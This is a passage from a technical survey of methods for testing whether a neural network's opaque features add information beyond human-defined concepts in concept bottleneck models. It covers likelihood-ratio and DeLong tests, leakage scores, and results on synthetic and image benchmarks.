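log-odds of Y = β₀ + β·C + γ·Z

and setting γ to zero gives the smaller one. The null hypothesis is γ = 0. The Wald test divides the estimated γ by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The likelihood-ratio test fits both models and doubles the difference in their log-likelihoods. If γ is zero, the result follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each added feature, at least in large samples.

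The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2n times the reduction in average log-loss, in nats, on the n training cases. A reduction of 0.020 across 1,000 cases gives a statistic of 40, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one added feature. These tests need no separate test set because the reference distribution accounts for the improvement an irrelevant feature would produce by chance.

These tests assume that the smaller model describes the effect of C correctly. On the XOR data, a likelihood-ratio test would decisively reject γ = 0 even though I(Y; Z | C) is zero. The test detects information that logistic regression can use, which is not always information that Z adds beyond C.

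### Why the DeLong test misleads

Medical researchers often report a second test, the DeLong test, which compares two classifiers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A classifier's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen severe knee a higher score than a randomly chosen mild one. The test, published in 1988, divides the difference between the two AUCs by an estimate of its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

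The two tests regularly disagree. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, cite a study of high-grade prostate cancer in which body mass index was a significant predictor alongside the established ones (p = 0.001), but the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not significant (p = 0.6). They then compared the tests on simulated data, generating 2,000 datasets of 500 people for each of many settings. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio and Wald tests wrongly found a contribution in about the intended 5% of datasets, and the DeLong test did so in at most 0.6%. The DeLong test was also more likely to miss a useful marker. In one setting, it detected a real contribution in only 10% of datasets, compared with 60% for the likelihood-ratio test.

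*Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) traces the DeLong test's failure to two causes. The first is that a regression estimates the marker's direction from the sample. When doctors compare two blood tests, they know in advance that a high value indicates disease, so a useless test is as likely to lower the AUC as to raise it. But if a useless marker happens to be lower in the sample's diseased patients, the regression gives it a negative weight, and the AUC usually goes up anyway. The second cause is that every patient's score depends on the same estimated weights, so the scores vary together from one sample to the next, whereas the DeLong formula treats patients as independent.

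Seshan and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets with a useless marker. The DeLong statistic should have had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but its mean was 0.353 and its variance was 0.232. With a variance this small, the statistic hardly ever falls beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. Doubling the sample size from 250 to 500 did not correct the mean or variance.

Seshan and colleagues also built a valid version of the AUC test. It splits the new marker into the part that a linear regression predicts from the existing features and the remainder, shuffles the remainder across patients, adds the two parts back together and refits both models. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the AUC difference for a marker that adds no information. In the setting where the Wald test detected a real contribution 60% of the time and the DeLong test 11%, this version detected it 53% of the time.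 They conclude that it works but has no advantage over the Wald test.

Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations and a theoretical argument. If the added predictor has no association with the outcome, the difference in AUC is not normally distributed, so the test loses power and becomes too conservative for small and moderate effects. They report no such problem for non-nested models. Seshan and colleagues call the test invalid for those models too, but their simulations partly support Demler and colleagues, since the false-positive rate was close to zero when both competing markers were useless and between 3% and 6% when both were fairly informative.

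#### Two hypotheses or one

Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved that tests of association and tests of improved prediction have the same null hypothesis, so the tests don't disagree because they address different questions. Let r(C) be the true probability of severe arthritis given the concepts, and r(C, Z) the true probability given both the concepts and the deep-network features. No score computed from C and Z has a higher ROC curve at any point than r(C, Z). Because r(C) is one such score, its curve is never above that of r(C, Z), so if the areas under the two curves are equal, the curves coincide everywhere. Pepe and colleagues derive from this that r(C, Z) = r(C) for practically every case, which means that Z adds no information beyond C.

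The argument is even shorter for another measure, the difference between the average predicted risk of severe and mild cases. Adding Z raises it by

E[(r(C, Z) − r(C))²] / (P(severe) · P(mild))

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so this measure improves whenever Z changes anyone's true risk.

Pepe and colleagues list ten hypotheses as equivalent, but one probably is not equivalent to the others. It concerns a measure with a single cut-off at the average risk: the share of severe cases above the cut-off minus the share of mild cases above it. In the earlier example of 100 knees, the activation split those with spurs into groups that were 100% and 60% severe. Both figures are above the average risk of 50%, so the measure stays at 0.6 even though the activation adds information.

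The theorem applies to true probabilities, not fitted models, and one test of a hypothesis can still be much better than another test of the same hypothesis. In simulations by Pepe and colleagues with 100 cases and 900 controls, the DeLong test wrongly indicated an improvement less than 0.5% of the time. They recommend testing the new predictor once, in the regression, and then estimating how much it improves prediction instead of testing again.

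#### The DeLong test on new cases

*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (2013) defends the AUC against some of this criticism. The DeLong test is meant to compare two fixed models on a test set that was not used to develop either, but the earlier simulations applied it to the training data. In 20,000 simulated comparisons of fixed models with equal AUCs, the test's false-positive rate was close to 5%.

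The likelihood-ratio test tests whether Z would improve the best model that unlimited training data could produce, whereas the DeLong test on new cases compares the two models as trained. Seshan and colleagues show why these hypotheses differ. When Z is useless, training still gives it a small weight by chance, so on new cases the larger model is the smaller one plus noise, and its AUC is truly lower. "Z adds no information" can therefore be true when "the two trained models have equal AUCs" is false, unless neither model predicts anything. With 500 training and 500 test cases, the DeLong test rejected equality in 7% to 9% of the simulations in which the first marker was informative and the second useless.

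The interval from the paired log-loss comparison also describes two trained classifiers, and adding useless activations pushes the gain below zero. A clear positive gain is therefore conservative evidence that the activations Z hold usable information, provided the concept-only classifier is strong. A gain near zero may only mean that error from estimating the extra weights has offset a real contribution.

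### Many activations

Under the chi-square distribution, the likelihood-ratio statistic for 64 useless activations averages 64, the number of added features. With 1,000 training cases, the hybrid therefore improves its training log-loss by an average of 64/2,000 = 0.032 nats by fitting noise, and the same weights worsen log-loss on new cases by roughly the same amount. An unpenalised hybrid would match the interpretable classifier on new cases only if the activations contributed about 0.032 nats of real signal, which is more than the entire gain in the worked example. Penalising the weights on Z reduces this overfitting.

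As the number of activations grows, the chi-square approximation fails. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* reports that the likelihood-ratio and Wald tests produce too many false positives in small samples with only 16 predictors. Once there are as many activations as training cases, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels perfectly. The best-fitting weights are then infinite, and neither test is usable. Penalizing large weights keeps them finite, but the test statistic no longer follows the chi-square distribution.

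One remedy is to learn how to compress Z into a single score using one group of patients, then apply the Wald test to that score in another group. The test then involves one additional weight instead of hundreds. Several newer methods also drop the assumption that C acts linearly.

#### Leave-out importance

This method compares the losses on new cases of the best available classifier trained with and without Z, as in the procedure above. It works with any classifier and any number of activations. However, if the null hypothesis holds, so that Z adds nothing, and both classifiers approach the same ideal predictions, the difference in their losses and its standard error shrink together. The normal approximation for the ideal gain then becomes unreliable, much as it does for the AUC. Evaluating the two classifiers on separate halves of the test set keeps the standard error from vanishing, but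 loses the precision that pairing provides.

#### Conditional permutation

If radiologists recorded a small number of yes-or-no findings, a researcher can restrict the shuffling of Z to knees with identical findings. When Z adds nothing to C, the shuffled datasets and the original are equally probable. Suppose the hybrid's gain on the real data exceeds its gain on all but 20 of 999 shuffled datasets. The p-value is then (20 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.021. It is valid for any classifier, even one that fits badly, provided that the knees come from different patients. The test loses power as the number of findings grows, because more knees have a unique combination of findings and their activations cannot be swapped with another knee's.

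Predicted concepts are continuous scores, so almost no two knees match exactly. The researcher must therefore estimate how Z varies with C and give more weight to exchanges that are plausible under that estimate. If the estimate is poor, the false-positive rate can exceed 5%. Estimating the distribution of one score is manageable, but estimating the joint distribution of several hundred activations is seldom realistic.

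#### The generalised covariance measure

This test uses two predictions from C: one of the label and one of a score s computed from Z. For each case, let eᵢ be the label minus its predicted probability, and uᵢ the score minus its predicted value. If Z adds nothing to C, these errors should have no tendency to go together. The statistic is

T = √n × (mean of eᵢuᵢ) / (standard deviation of eᵢuᵢ)

which is approximately normal under the null hypothesis if both predictions are good enough. The requirement applies to the product of their typical errors, which must shrink faster than 1/√n. Two flexible regressions whose errors each shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3) satisfy it, since the product shrinks as n^(−2/3). When Z has many dimensions, the researcher can compute T for each and compare the largest with its simulated distribution.

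The test cannot detect associations that cancel out when averaged across concept values. In the earlier example, where the label Y is the XOR of a concept and Z, Y and Z always agree when the concept is absent and always differ when it is present. The two covariances are therefore 1/4 and −1/4, which average to zero.

#### What no test can do

A better method cannot fully remove these weaknesses, as Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020). If a test falsely rejects "Z adds nothing to C" at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution of Y, Z and C in which that statement is true, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the statement is false. This holds at every sample size, so such a test is no more useful than rejecting at random 5% of the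 time.

This is because a continuous C can contain a hidden copy of the opaque feature Z. For example, a concept score of 0.8 might have many further decimal places, with the digits from the tenth place onwards encoding Z. Z then adds nothing to the exact score. But no method can learn the code from 1,000 cases, so the data look just like data in which Z does add information. A test that guards against this can never reject the hypothesis that Z adds nothing. The example is contrived, but the leaky digit scores that Mahinpei and colleagues found are a milder version of it.

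Every workable test therefore depends on an assumption that excludes such cases. The generalised covariance measure assumes that the errors of its two regressions shrink quickly enough as the sample grows. Conditional permutation assumes a good estimate of how Z depends on C. The theorem does not apply to recorded findings with a limited number of values, because they have no further decimal places that could hide information. It also does not apply to the more modest question about usable information. Held-out data can show whether a stated classifier predicts new cases better with Z than without it.

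### Claiming that there is no useful gain

The true gain may be above zero even when the estimate does not differ significantly from zero. In the worked example, the lead over boosted trees was 0.005 nats with an interval from −0.010 to 0.020, which is compatible with no contribution or with one as large as the original estimate. To claim that Z adds nothing useful, the researcher has to state in advance the smallest gain that would be useful, and then show that the true gain is probably smaller.

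Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2015), in *Inferential Methods to Assess the Difference in the Area Under the Curve*, developed the corresponding mathematics for the AUC. Their null hypothesis is that new markers improve the AUC by no more than a margin δ, so rejecting it shows that the improvement is larger than δ. They also give a confidence interval for the improvement, whose upper end can support the opposite claim, that the improvement is smaller than the margin. They note that the margin can be large if the existing model is weak but should be smaller if the model is already strong.

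For log-loss, one reasonable yardstick is the cost of leaving out the least useful finding that radiologists still think worth recording. Suppose this is 0.010 nats, and the researcher writes it down as the margin before opening the test set. The claim "no useful gain" requires the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval to lie below it. With the lead of 0.005 and a standard error of 0.0079, the upper end is

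0.005 + 1.645 × 0.0079 = 0.018

so the claim fails. With 10,000 test knees and the same average and spread, the standard error would be 0.0025 and the upper end 0.009, which is below the margin. The two-sided interval would then run from 0.0001 to 0.0099. The gain would be statistically significant and too small to be useful, and the researcher could report both without contradiction.

Researchers can calculate the required sample size beforehand. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a margin of 0.010, a study needs about 3,900 independent test cases to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim if the true gain is zero, and about 15,500 if the true gain is 0.005. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval invalidates the test, because one can always pick a margin just above the interval's upper end.

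A claim of no useful gain needs more scrutiny in one respect than a claim of a gain, because a badly tuned hybrid fails to use whatever information Z contains, which usually makes a gain harder to show. The researcher should therefore show that the same set-up detects a known finding after it is removed from C, and should repeat the comparison with half the training cases. If the gain is clearly larger with the full training set, more data might raise it above the margin, so the claim holds only for classifiers trained on about this many patients.

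## Experiments on synthetic data with a known answer

On the knee data, nobody knows how much a network's activations add to the radiologists' findings, so nobody can check whether a test gave the right result. With synthetic data, the researchers write the rule that produces the label and decide how much of the label the concepts determine, so they can often work out the correct result in advance.

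In a toy dataset from Mahinpei and colleagues, the information that a missing concept adds can be calculated exactly. Each case starts from three independent random numbers, and the concepts c₁, c₂ and c₃ record whether each number is positive. The label is "yes" when at least two of them are. The classifier sees seven values derived from the three numbers. If the list of concepts omits c₃, the label is still certain in the half of cases where c₁ and c₂ agree. In the other half, the label equals c₃, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The missing concept therefore adds 0.5 bits on average. A classifier given only c₁ and c₂ has to guess in the second half, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues put the ceiling at about 83%, but their network scored 75% when they trained it on the true values of the two concepts.

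### Concept scores that carry more than their concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a concept bottleneck model on these data with one unit for c₁, one for c₂ and no side channel. It reached an AUC of 0.999, although the true values of the two concepts allow at most 0.875. The extra information must have come through the two concept scores. Each score alone predicted c₃ with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score that held only its own concept would have had 0.5. If these leaky scores were used as C, a test of whether the activations add information would not detect that c₃ is missing from the concepts.

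Joint training encourages this, because it rewards the concept scores for carrying anything that helps to predict the label. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues had already reported leakage in jointly trained models. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that it also happens when the concept network never sees the label. Their test with the absent digits 4 and 5 was one example. In another, the data had two input features, three mutually exclusive concepts and a label boundary that cut across the concepts. They trained one network to predict the concepts and a second to predict the label from its output:

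| Input to the label classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Concept scores limited to between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Unlimited concept scores | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The first network identified the right concept in only 87% of cases, yet its scores predicted the label far better than the true concepts did. Each score reflects how far a case lies from the boundary between concepts, so the three scores together nearly determine the case's position in the original data. Restricting the scores to the range 0 to 1 distorted these positions and lowered accuracy by more than six points. The amount of leakage therefore depends on the network's design as well as the choice of concepts.

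The concepts don't even need a meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and labelled every image of a 0, 1, 6 or 7 by the side of each plane on which it fell. They then predicted whether the digit was even, either from these yes-or-no values or from a network's scores for them:

| Number of random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Network's scores |
|---|---|---|
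| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

The soft scores always did better, but even without them, a hundred meaningless cuts locate an image well enough to predict its label in 78% of cases (first column). High accuracy from a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts themselves matter to the task.

Uninformative concepts can also be close to the right ones. In another example, about half of all apples and half of all grapefruit sell, so knowing the fruit doesn't help predict sales. But only the small apples and the acidic grapefruit sell, so replacing the two concepts with "small apple" and "acidic grapefruit" predicts sales perfectly. Opaque features that encoded size and acidity would produce a large gain over the original concepts, and splitting those concepts would fix the problem.

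### Planting leakage

In these experiments leakage was a by-product of training. Makonnen and colleagues built a generator that lets them turn it up and down. Every case has d random features. The generator mixes the first b of them at random into one probability per concept, and draws each true concept with that probability. It then mixes the remaining features into a second set of scores, the leakage. No network predicts the concepts in this experiment. The generator constructs the "predicted" concepts directly:

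ĉ = σ(Ax + Bx + noise)

Here x stands for the features, A uses only the first b features, B uses only the rest, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The label is one of five classes and depends on both the true concepts and the leakage Bx. Increasing b leaves fewer features for the leakage, so the estimated I(Y; Ĉ | C) should fall.

Makonnen and colleagues tried 30 values of b in each setting and averaged five runs. The settings combined 500, 2,000 or 10,000 cases with 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts, two noise levels and three kinds of classifier. The estimates fell as b rose in nearly all settings. Boosted trees followed the planted change most reliably, and a small neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forests often gave negative estimates, and with noisy data or few cases their estimates hardly changed with b, so someone using a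 random forest could have missed the planted leakage.

The experiment tests the direction of the estimates but not their size, because Makonnen and colleagues did not compute the true value of I(Y; Ĉ | C). It also includes no case with zero leakage. They kept b below d − k, where k is the number of concepts, so more than 50 features always contributed to the leakage. The results therefore don't show how often the measure would report leakage when there is none.

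Changing b also alters how well the predicted concepts match the true ones. If the features are independent and equally variable, the correlation between Ax and Ax + Bx for a given concept is about √(b/d). With 500 features, that is 0.45 when b is 100 and 0.89 when b is 400. The settings with the most leakage also have the worst concept predictions.

In a more realistic trial, Makonnen and colleagues kept the synthetic features, concepts and labels but trained an actual concept bottleneck model on 10,000 cases. They varied how heavily training weighted concept errors relative to label errors. As they had expected, the estimated leakage fell as this weight rose. It was also lower overall than with constructed concepts.

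### Two leakage scores

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* turns its comparison of predicted concepts with true ones into two scores. Concept-task leakage for one concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)] / H(Y))

so it is the label information that the prediction has in excess of the true concept, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. The score for a whole model is the average over its concepts. Inter-concept leakage applies the same idea to pairs: it measures how much more information two predicted concepts carry about each other than the true concepts do.

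The two-out-of-three dataset provides an easy case to compute. The label is evenly split, so H(Y) is one bit. If c₁ is positive, the label is "yes" 75% of the time, and if c₁ is negative, it is "no" 75% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.811 bits, so I(c₁; Y) = 0.189. Suppose the predicted ĉ₁ reveals both c₁ and c₃ exactly. Knowing any two of the three concepts leaves half a bit of uncertainty, so I(ĉ₁; Y) = 0.5 and

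CTL = (0.5 − 0.189) / 1 = 0.311

Now suppose the network is less accurate, and ĉ₁ reveals c₁ and c₃ with independent errors in 15.5% of cases each. In half the cases the two readings agree, and the label matches them with a probability of 84.5%, which leaves 0.622 bits. In the other half they disagree and leave a full bit. The information about the label is

1 − (0.5 × 0.622 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.189 bits

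which equals that of the true concept, so concept-task leakage is zero. The prediction has lost some information about its own concept and gained the same amount from a concept that isn't on the list. Nothing else would look wrong, since a concept prediction that is right 84.5% of the time is unremarkable.

The measure used by Makonnen and colleagues detects this leakage because it measures what ĉ₁ adds once the true concepts are known. The label is uncertain only when c₁ and c₂ disagree, which happens in half of the cases. In those cases, the information about c₃ in ĉ₁ provides 1 − 0.622 = 0.378 bits about the label, or 0.189 bits averaged over all cases. Inter-concept leakage would also detect it if ĉ₂ carried c₃ with the same error rate, because the two scores would then share 0.17 bits, whereas the true c₁ and c₂ share none. If ĉ₁ carries c₃ but ĉ₂ has no leakage, inter-concept leakage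 is also zero.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* induces leakage through training choices and reports that the two scores strongly predict how models respond to interventions. This is evidence that the scores work in practice, but it is less direct than checking them against a known amount of planted leakage.

### Robots with a missing concept

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) used images instead of columns of random numbers. Its first generator draws cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points to a robot's score, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. Robots that score above 16.5 are almost always Glorps, and the rest are almost always Drents. A classifier that knew every feature would be right 99% of the time.

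The robots' feet come in ten subtypes, five pointy and five flat, but only six appear in the training images. One list of concepts records whether the feet are pointy. A second list has a separate concept for each of the six subtypes, as if an annotator had written down everything visible in the training images. In the test images, 40% of robots have feet that match none of the six, so the second list cannot represent whether those feet are pointy. Both lists omit elbows, and at 32 by 32 pixels the concept detector identifies knees no better than chance.

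Skirzyński and colleagues trained a standard concept bottleneck model and three models that also pass other image information to the label predictor. The concept embedding model is the gated design described earlier. The probabilistic model represents each concept as a distribution over vectors. The energy-based model predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts after that. The "corrected" columns give the accuracy after supplying the true value of every concept for robots whose prediction had more than a 20% chance of changing:

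| Model | Foot shape listed | Same, corrected | Six subtypes listed | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

As expected, the concept embedding model has no advantage over the standard bottleneck when the concept list includes foot shape, and leads by eight points when it doesn't. Correcting the misread concepts shrinks the lead to two points, so much of it came from making up for those errors. The energy-based model receives the same images but falls almost four points behind the standard bottleneck on the incomplete list. Testing only that model would have suggested that the images contained no additional information.

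An ordinary opaque network scored 88%, more than any of the four models did with the incomplete list, even after corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues could investigate why because they knew which concept was missing. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read foot shape from the concept embedding model's vectors. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet was right for at least 99% of such robots. When trained on familiar feet, it was right for between 30% and 90% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, depending on the random seed. The vectors contained the missing concept, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar feet could not reliably use. Removing the concept errors from the energy-based model's training objective raised its accuracy by eight points, because learning the incomplete list had made its encoding of the image worse.

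#### Machine-labelled concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues also studied noisy concepts by using CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, instead of the generator to label the second list. They used a version of the bottleneck model designed for such labels, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 54% after they corrected every concept. To find out why, they repeated the interventions with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This left every yes-or-no answer unchanged, yet accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11 points, compared with 15 points when they supplied the correct values.

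They conclude that the model relied on information in the exact scores beyond the concept values. The control strongly supports this, but it may overstate the effect. An intervention in this model replaces a score with one near the top or bottom of its training range, and the predictor may have rarely seen several extreme scores together.

#### A low score for a model that bypasses its concepts

On the incomplete list, Skirzyński and colleagues also calculated both leakage scores:

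| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from a single random seed, so the small difference between the concept embedding and probabilistic models may be chance. The energy-based model scores near zero because it predicts the label from the image without using its concept scores, so those scores don't need to carry extra information about the label. Both measures cover only the concept scores, so they cannot detect a side channel that bypasses them.

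Correcting a model's concepts can reveal that it was bypassing them and predicting directly from the image. When foot shape was among the listed concepts, correcting one concept per robot lowered the energy-based model's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%, because the correction made the model predict from its concepts instead of the image. With machine-labelled concepts, the same step lowered accuracy from 84% to 66%.

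### Sudoku boards with complete concepts

The second generator of Skirzyński and colleagues produces images of completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid if all 27 hold. The true concepts determine the label, so I(Y; Z | C) is zero.

Each model had to reach 99% accuracy on the boards it labelled and could leave the rest to a person. With clear images, the standard bottleneck labelled 80% of boards and the opaque network labelled 3%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the opaque network did poorly because it had to learn the whole rule at once, from only 600 training boards. With blurred images, the standard bottleneck labelled 59%, while the three models with extra image information labelled between 34% and 40%. Blurring made the concept predictions worse, but no side channel could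 recover a misread digit, because all the models received the digits from the same separate recogniser.

Small errors in the concepts also accumulate. With clear images, the detector got 97.5% of individual constraints right, but a quarter of the boards still had at least one wrong concept. The share would have been about half if the errors were independent, but one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block together. With blurred images, accuracy per constraint fell to 92.3% and the share of boards with an error rose to 59%.

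The Sudoku rule also helps with unreliable labels. When Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, a bottleneck model with the validity rule built in lost no accuracy, one that had to learn the rule from the concepts lost about five points, and the opaque network lost about twenty. If many labels are wrong, an opaque network can do worse than a classifier built on the concepts, even if its input contains all the information in the concepts.

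### Natural images and text

A generator contains only the influences its designers built into it. The robots' colours, for example, have no connection with their type, so no model can gain from using colour as a shortcut. For hospital X-rays, nobody has a complete list of what varies with the label, which is usually why researchers test the activations. Synthetic experiments can show that a test finds a missing foot shape, but not how often real lists of concepts have gaps of that size. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to hold for real tasks with the same underlying mechanism, but warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic.

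They also checked one result on real photographs. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images, correcting concepts that clinicians had recorded raised accuracy from 69% to 84%. When CLIP supplied the labels instead, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy from 70% to 60%, although correcting all of them brought it back to 69%. In a single run on photographs of 25 bird species, correcting all the CLIP-labelled concepts lowered accuracy from 85% to 45%.

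Real text is harder to imitate. The robot benchmark includes captions that a language model wrote from each robot's list of body parts, with instructions not to invent locations or scenarios. Apart from their wording, these captions add little to the list. Real text, such as a doctor's note or a restaurant review, also reflects who wrote it, when and for whom, and an embedding can pick up any of these.

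## Image benchmarks: accuracy gained and features used

Most experiments with side channels use public collections of photographs with annotated concepts. Nobody knows how much information a side channel truly adds for these images, but a researcher can give a classifier only the annotated concepts and measure its accuracy.

### Post-hoc models with and without a residual

Yuksekgonul and colleagues started with pretrained networks. To score an image for a concept such as "stripes", they trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of 50 images that show the concept from those of 50 that don't. The score is the position of the image's embedding along the direction perpendicular to that classifier's decision boundary. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the label from all the concept scores. In the hybrid version described earlier, the residual added to the frozen sparse classifier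 is also linear.

They tested both versions on six datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, COCO-Stuff contains everyday scenes with 20 objects to detect, and CUB contains 200 species of bird. HAM10000 and ISIC contain benign and malignant skin lesions. The figures are accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, AUC for the skin lesions and mean average precision, another measure of ranking, for COCO-Stuff:

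| Dataset | Number of concepts | Concepts only | With residual | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.701 |
| COCO-Stuff | 170 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| CUB | 112 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| ISIC | 8 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 |

The residual closes at least three-quarters of the gap on every dataset, but the ISIC figure is uncertain (standard error 0.056 over ten runs).

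This recovery is less informative than it looks. On the CIFAR datasets, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the original classifier is itself linear in the embedding, with scores w·z. The concept scores are also linear in the embedding, so the frozen concept classifier amounts to v·z for some v. The residual can therefore reproduce the original classifier exactly by learning

r(z) = (w − v)·z

This would work even if the concepts were useless, because the residual would cancel their contribution. The hybrid's accuracy therefore shows that the residual was trained successfully, but it is not evidence of the concepts' quality. The "concepts only" column provides that evidence.

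Yuksekgonul and colleagues also checked which predictions the residual changed on the two CIFAR datasets. It mostly changed predictions where the concept classifier had low confidence, and the changes corrected mistakes. Both results are consistent with a residual that supplies missing information. The corrections are stronger evidence than the link with low confidence, because adding a moderate amount to a score changes low-confidence predictions most easily, whatever the amount represents.

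### How much of the gap is missing information

Concept-only classifiers are less accurate than classifiers that use opaque features, but several experiments narrow the gap without adding any opaque inputs. This suggests that information missing from the concept lists is not the only cause of the gap.

In one of them, Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the 170 annotated concepts with descriptions from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". CLIP's text encoder turned each description into a direction in the embedding. With 527 of these concepts, concept-only accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52% to 60%. The residual's contribution fell from 16 points to 9 on CIFAR-100, from 9.4 to 4.1 on CIFAR-10, and from 2.7 to 1.4 on COCO-Stuff. The longer list of describable concepts thus supplied about half of what the opaque features had added.

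The meanings of the concepts may not account for all of the accuracy. Each added direction preserves another dimension of the embedding, and Mahinpei and colleagues showed, using random planes, that a long list of meaningless concepts can also predict well. Repeating the experiment with 527 random directions would separate the effect of the concepts' meanings from the effect of their number.

On CUB, changing how the network learned the concept scores was enough to slightly exceed the original network's accuracy. With the same 112 concepts, the same frozen network and a linear label predictor, a jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 62.9%, compared with 61.2% for the original network. It needed concept labels for every training image, whereas the post-hoc version needed only 50 pairs of images per concept. Some of the improvement may come from leakage, which joint training encourages.

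In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) prevented such leakage by passing only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor. On CUB, this "hard" model identified 79.5% of birds, compared with 82.7% for the best jointly trained model with soft scores. Both figures are higher than those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, partly because Havasi's team fine-tuned a larger network. In their version of CUB, the annotated concepts determine the species, so the three-point gap cannot be due to a missing concept.

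Havasi and colleagues attribute the gap to predicting each concept separately. Suppose the animal in an unclear photograph is equally likely to have either fur or scales. Half the time, a model that draws the two answers independently gives the animal both fur and scales, or neither. Havasi and colleagues instead predicted the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts already predicted. The share of photographs with all 112 concepts right rose from 68.0% to 81.4%, and species accuracy rose to 81.7%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap.

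The result was the same on hospital records. The task was to predict a patient's early-warning score, from 0 to 15, using concepts such as "severe fever". The sequential model reached 48.5%, and the best soft model reached 48.0%. On both datasets, better concept prediction could also provide most or all of the advantage of leaky scores.

### Measuring completeness

To study incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues withheld groups of concepts, such as everything about wing colour, and added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables, 100 for the birds and 20 for the hospital records. With the side channel, the hard model performed as well as the jointly trained soft one.

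Havasi and colleagues could also switch off the side channel. A small network learns which values the unnamed variables usually take for given concepts, and the model averages its predictions over those values. Accuracy then matched that of a model trained without a side channel. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel holds exactly the information that the listed concepts lack. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the accuracies would also match if the side channel also repeated the listed concepts.

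The comparison between the two modes gives a completeness score:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

By the chain rule, one minus this score is I(Y; X | C) / I(Y; C, X), the share of the available information about the label that the concepts lack. In the dataset where the label is "yes" if at least two of three concepts are present, omitting one concept gives a score of 0.5. Havasi and colleagues estimate both terms from the trained model's log-loss, so in practice the score measures information that this model can use.

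On CUB, the score reached 1 before the annotated concepts reached their highest accuracy, because some annotations describe things the photograph doesn't show. If two species differ only in belly colour and the belly is out of sight, the annotation is the only way to tell them apart. A score of 1 therefore means that the image adds nothing to the concepts, even if the concepts may still leave the species uncertain.

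The completeness score measures how much information a model's side channel adds, not how much the model relies on that channel. Havasi and colleagues present it as a guide to reliance, but Debot and Marra give a counterexample. Suppose the concepts determine the label, one unit in the side channel holds the label, and a linear classifier gives all its weight to that unit. Completeness is 1 because the unit's value can be worked out from the concepts, yet changing a concept would not change the prediction.

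### Three interventions

Zabounidis and colleagues measured reliance directly. Their network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, ends in a concept layer and a residual layer of 0 to 64 units, and they trained each version three times. During training, the label predictor received the true concepts, and label errors updated the residual layer but not the concept layer. Training therefore did not push the concept scores to encode extra information about the label.

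After training, they replaced one input at a time. They replaced the predicted concepts with the annotated ones, then with those predicted for a different, randomly chosen image, and finally replaced the residual with a random one. If the concepts are complete and the classifier uses them, random concepts should reduce accuracy almost to chance, and random residuals should make little difference.

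| Dataset | Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, concepts per species | Concepts only | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| | With residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
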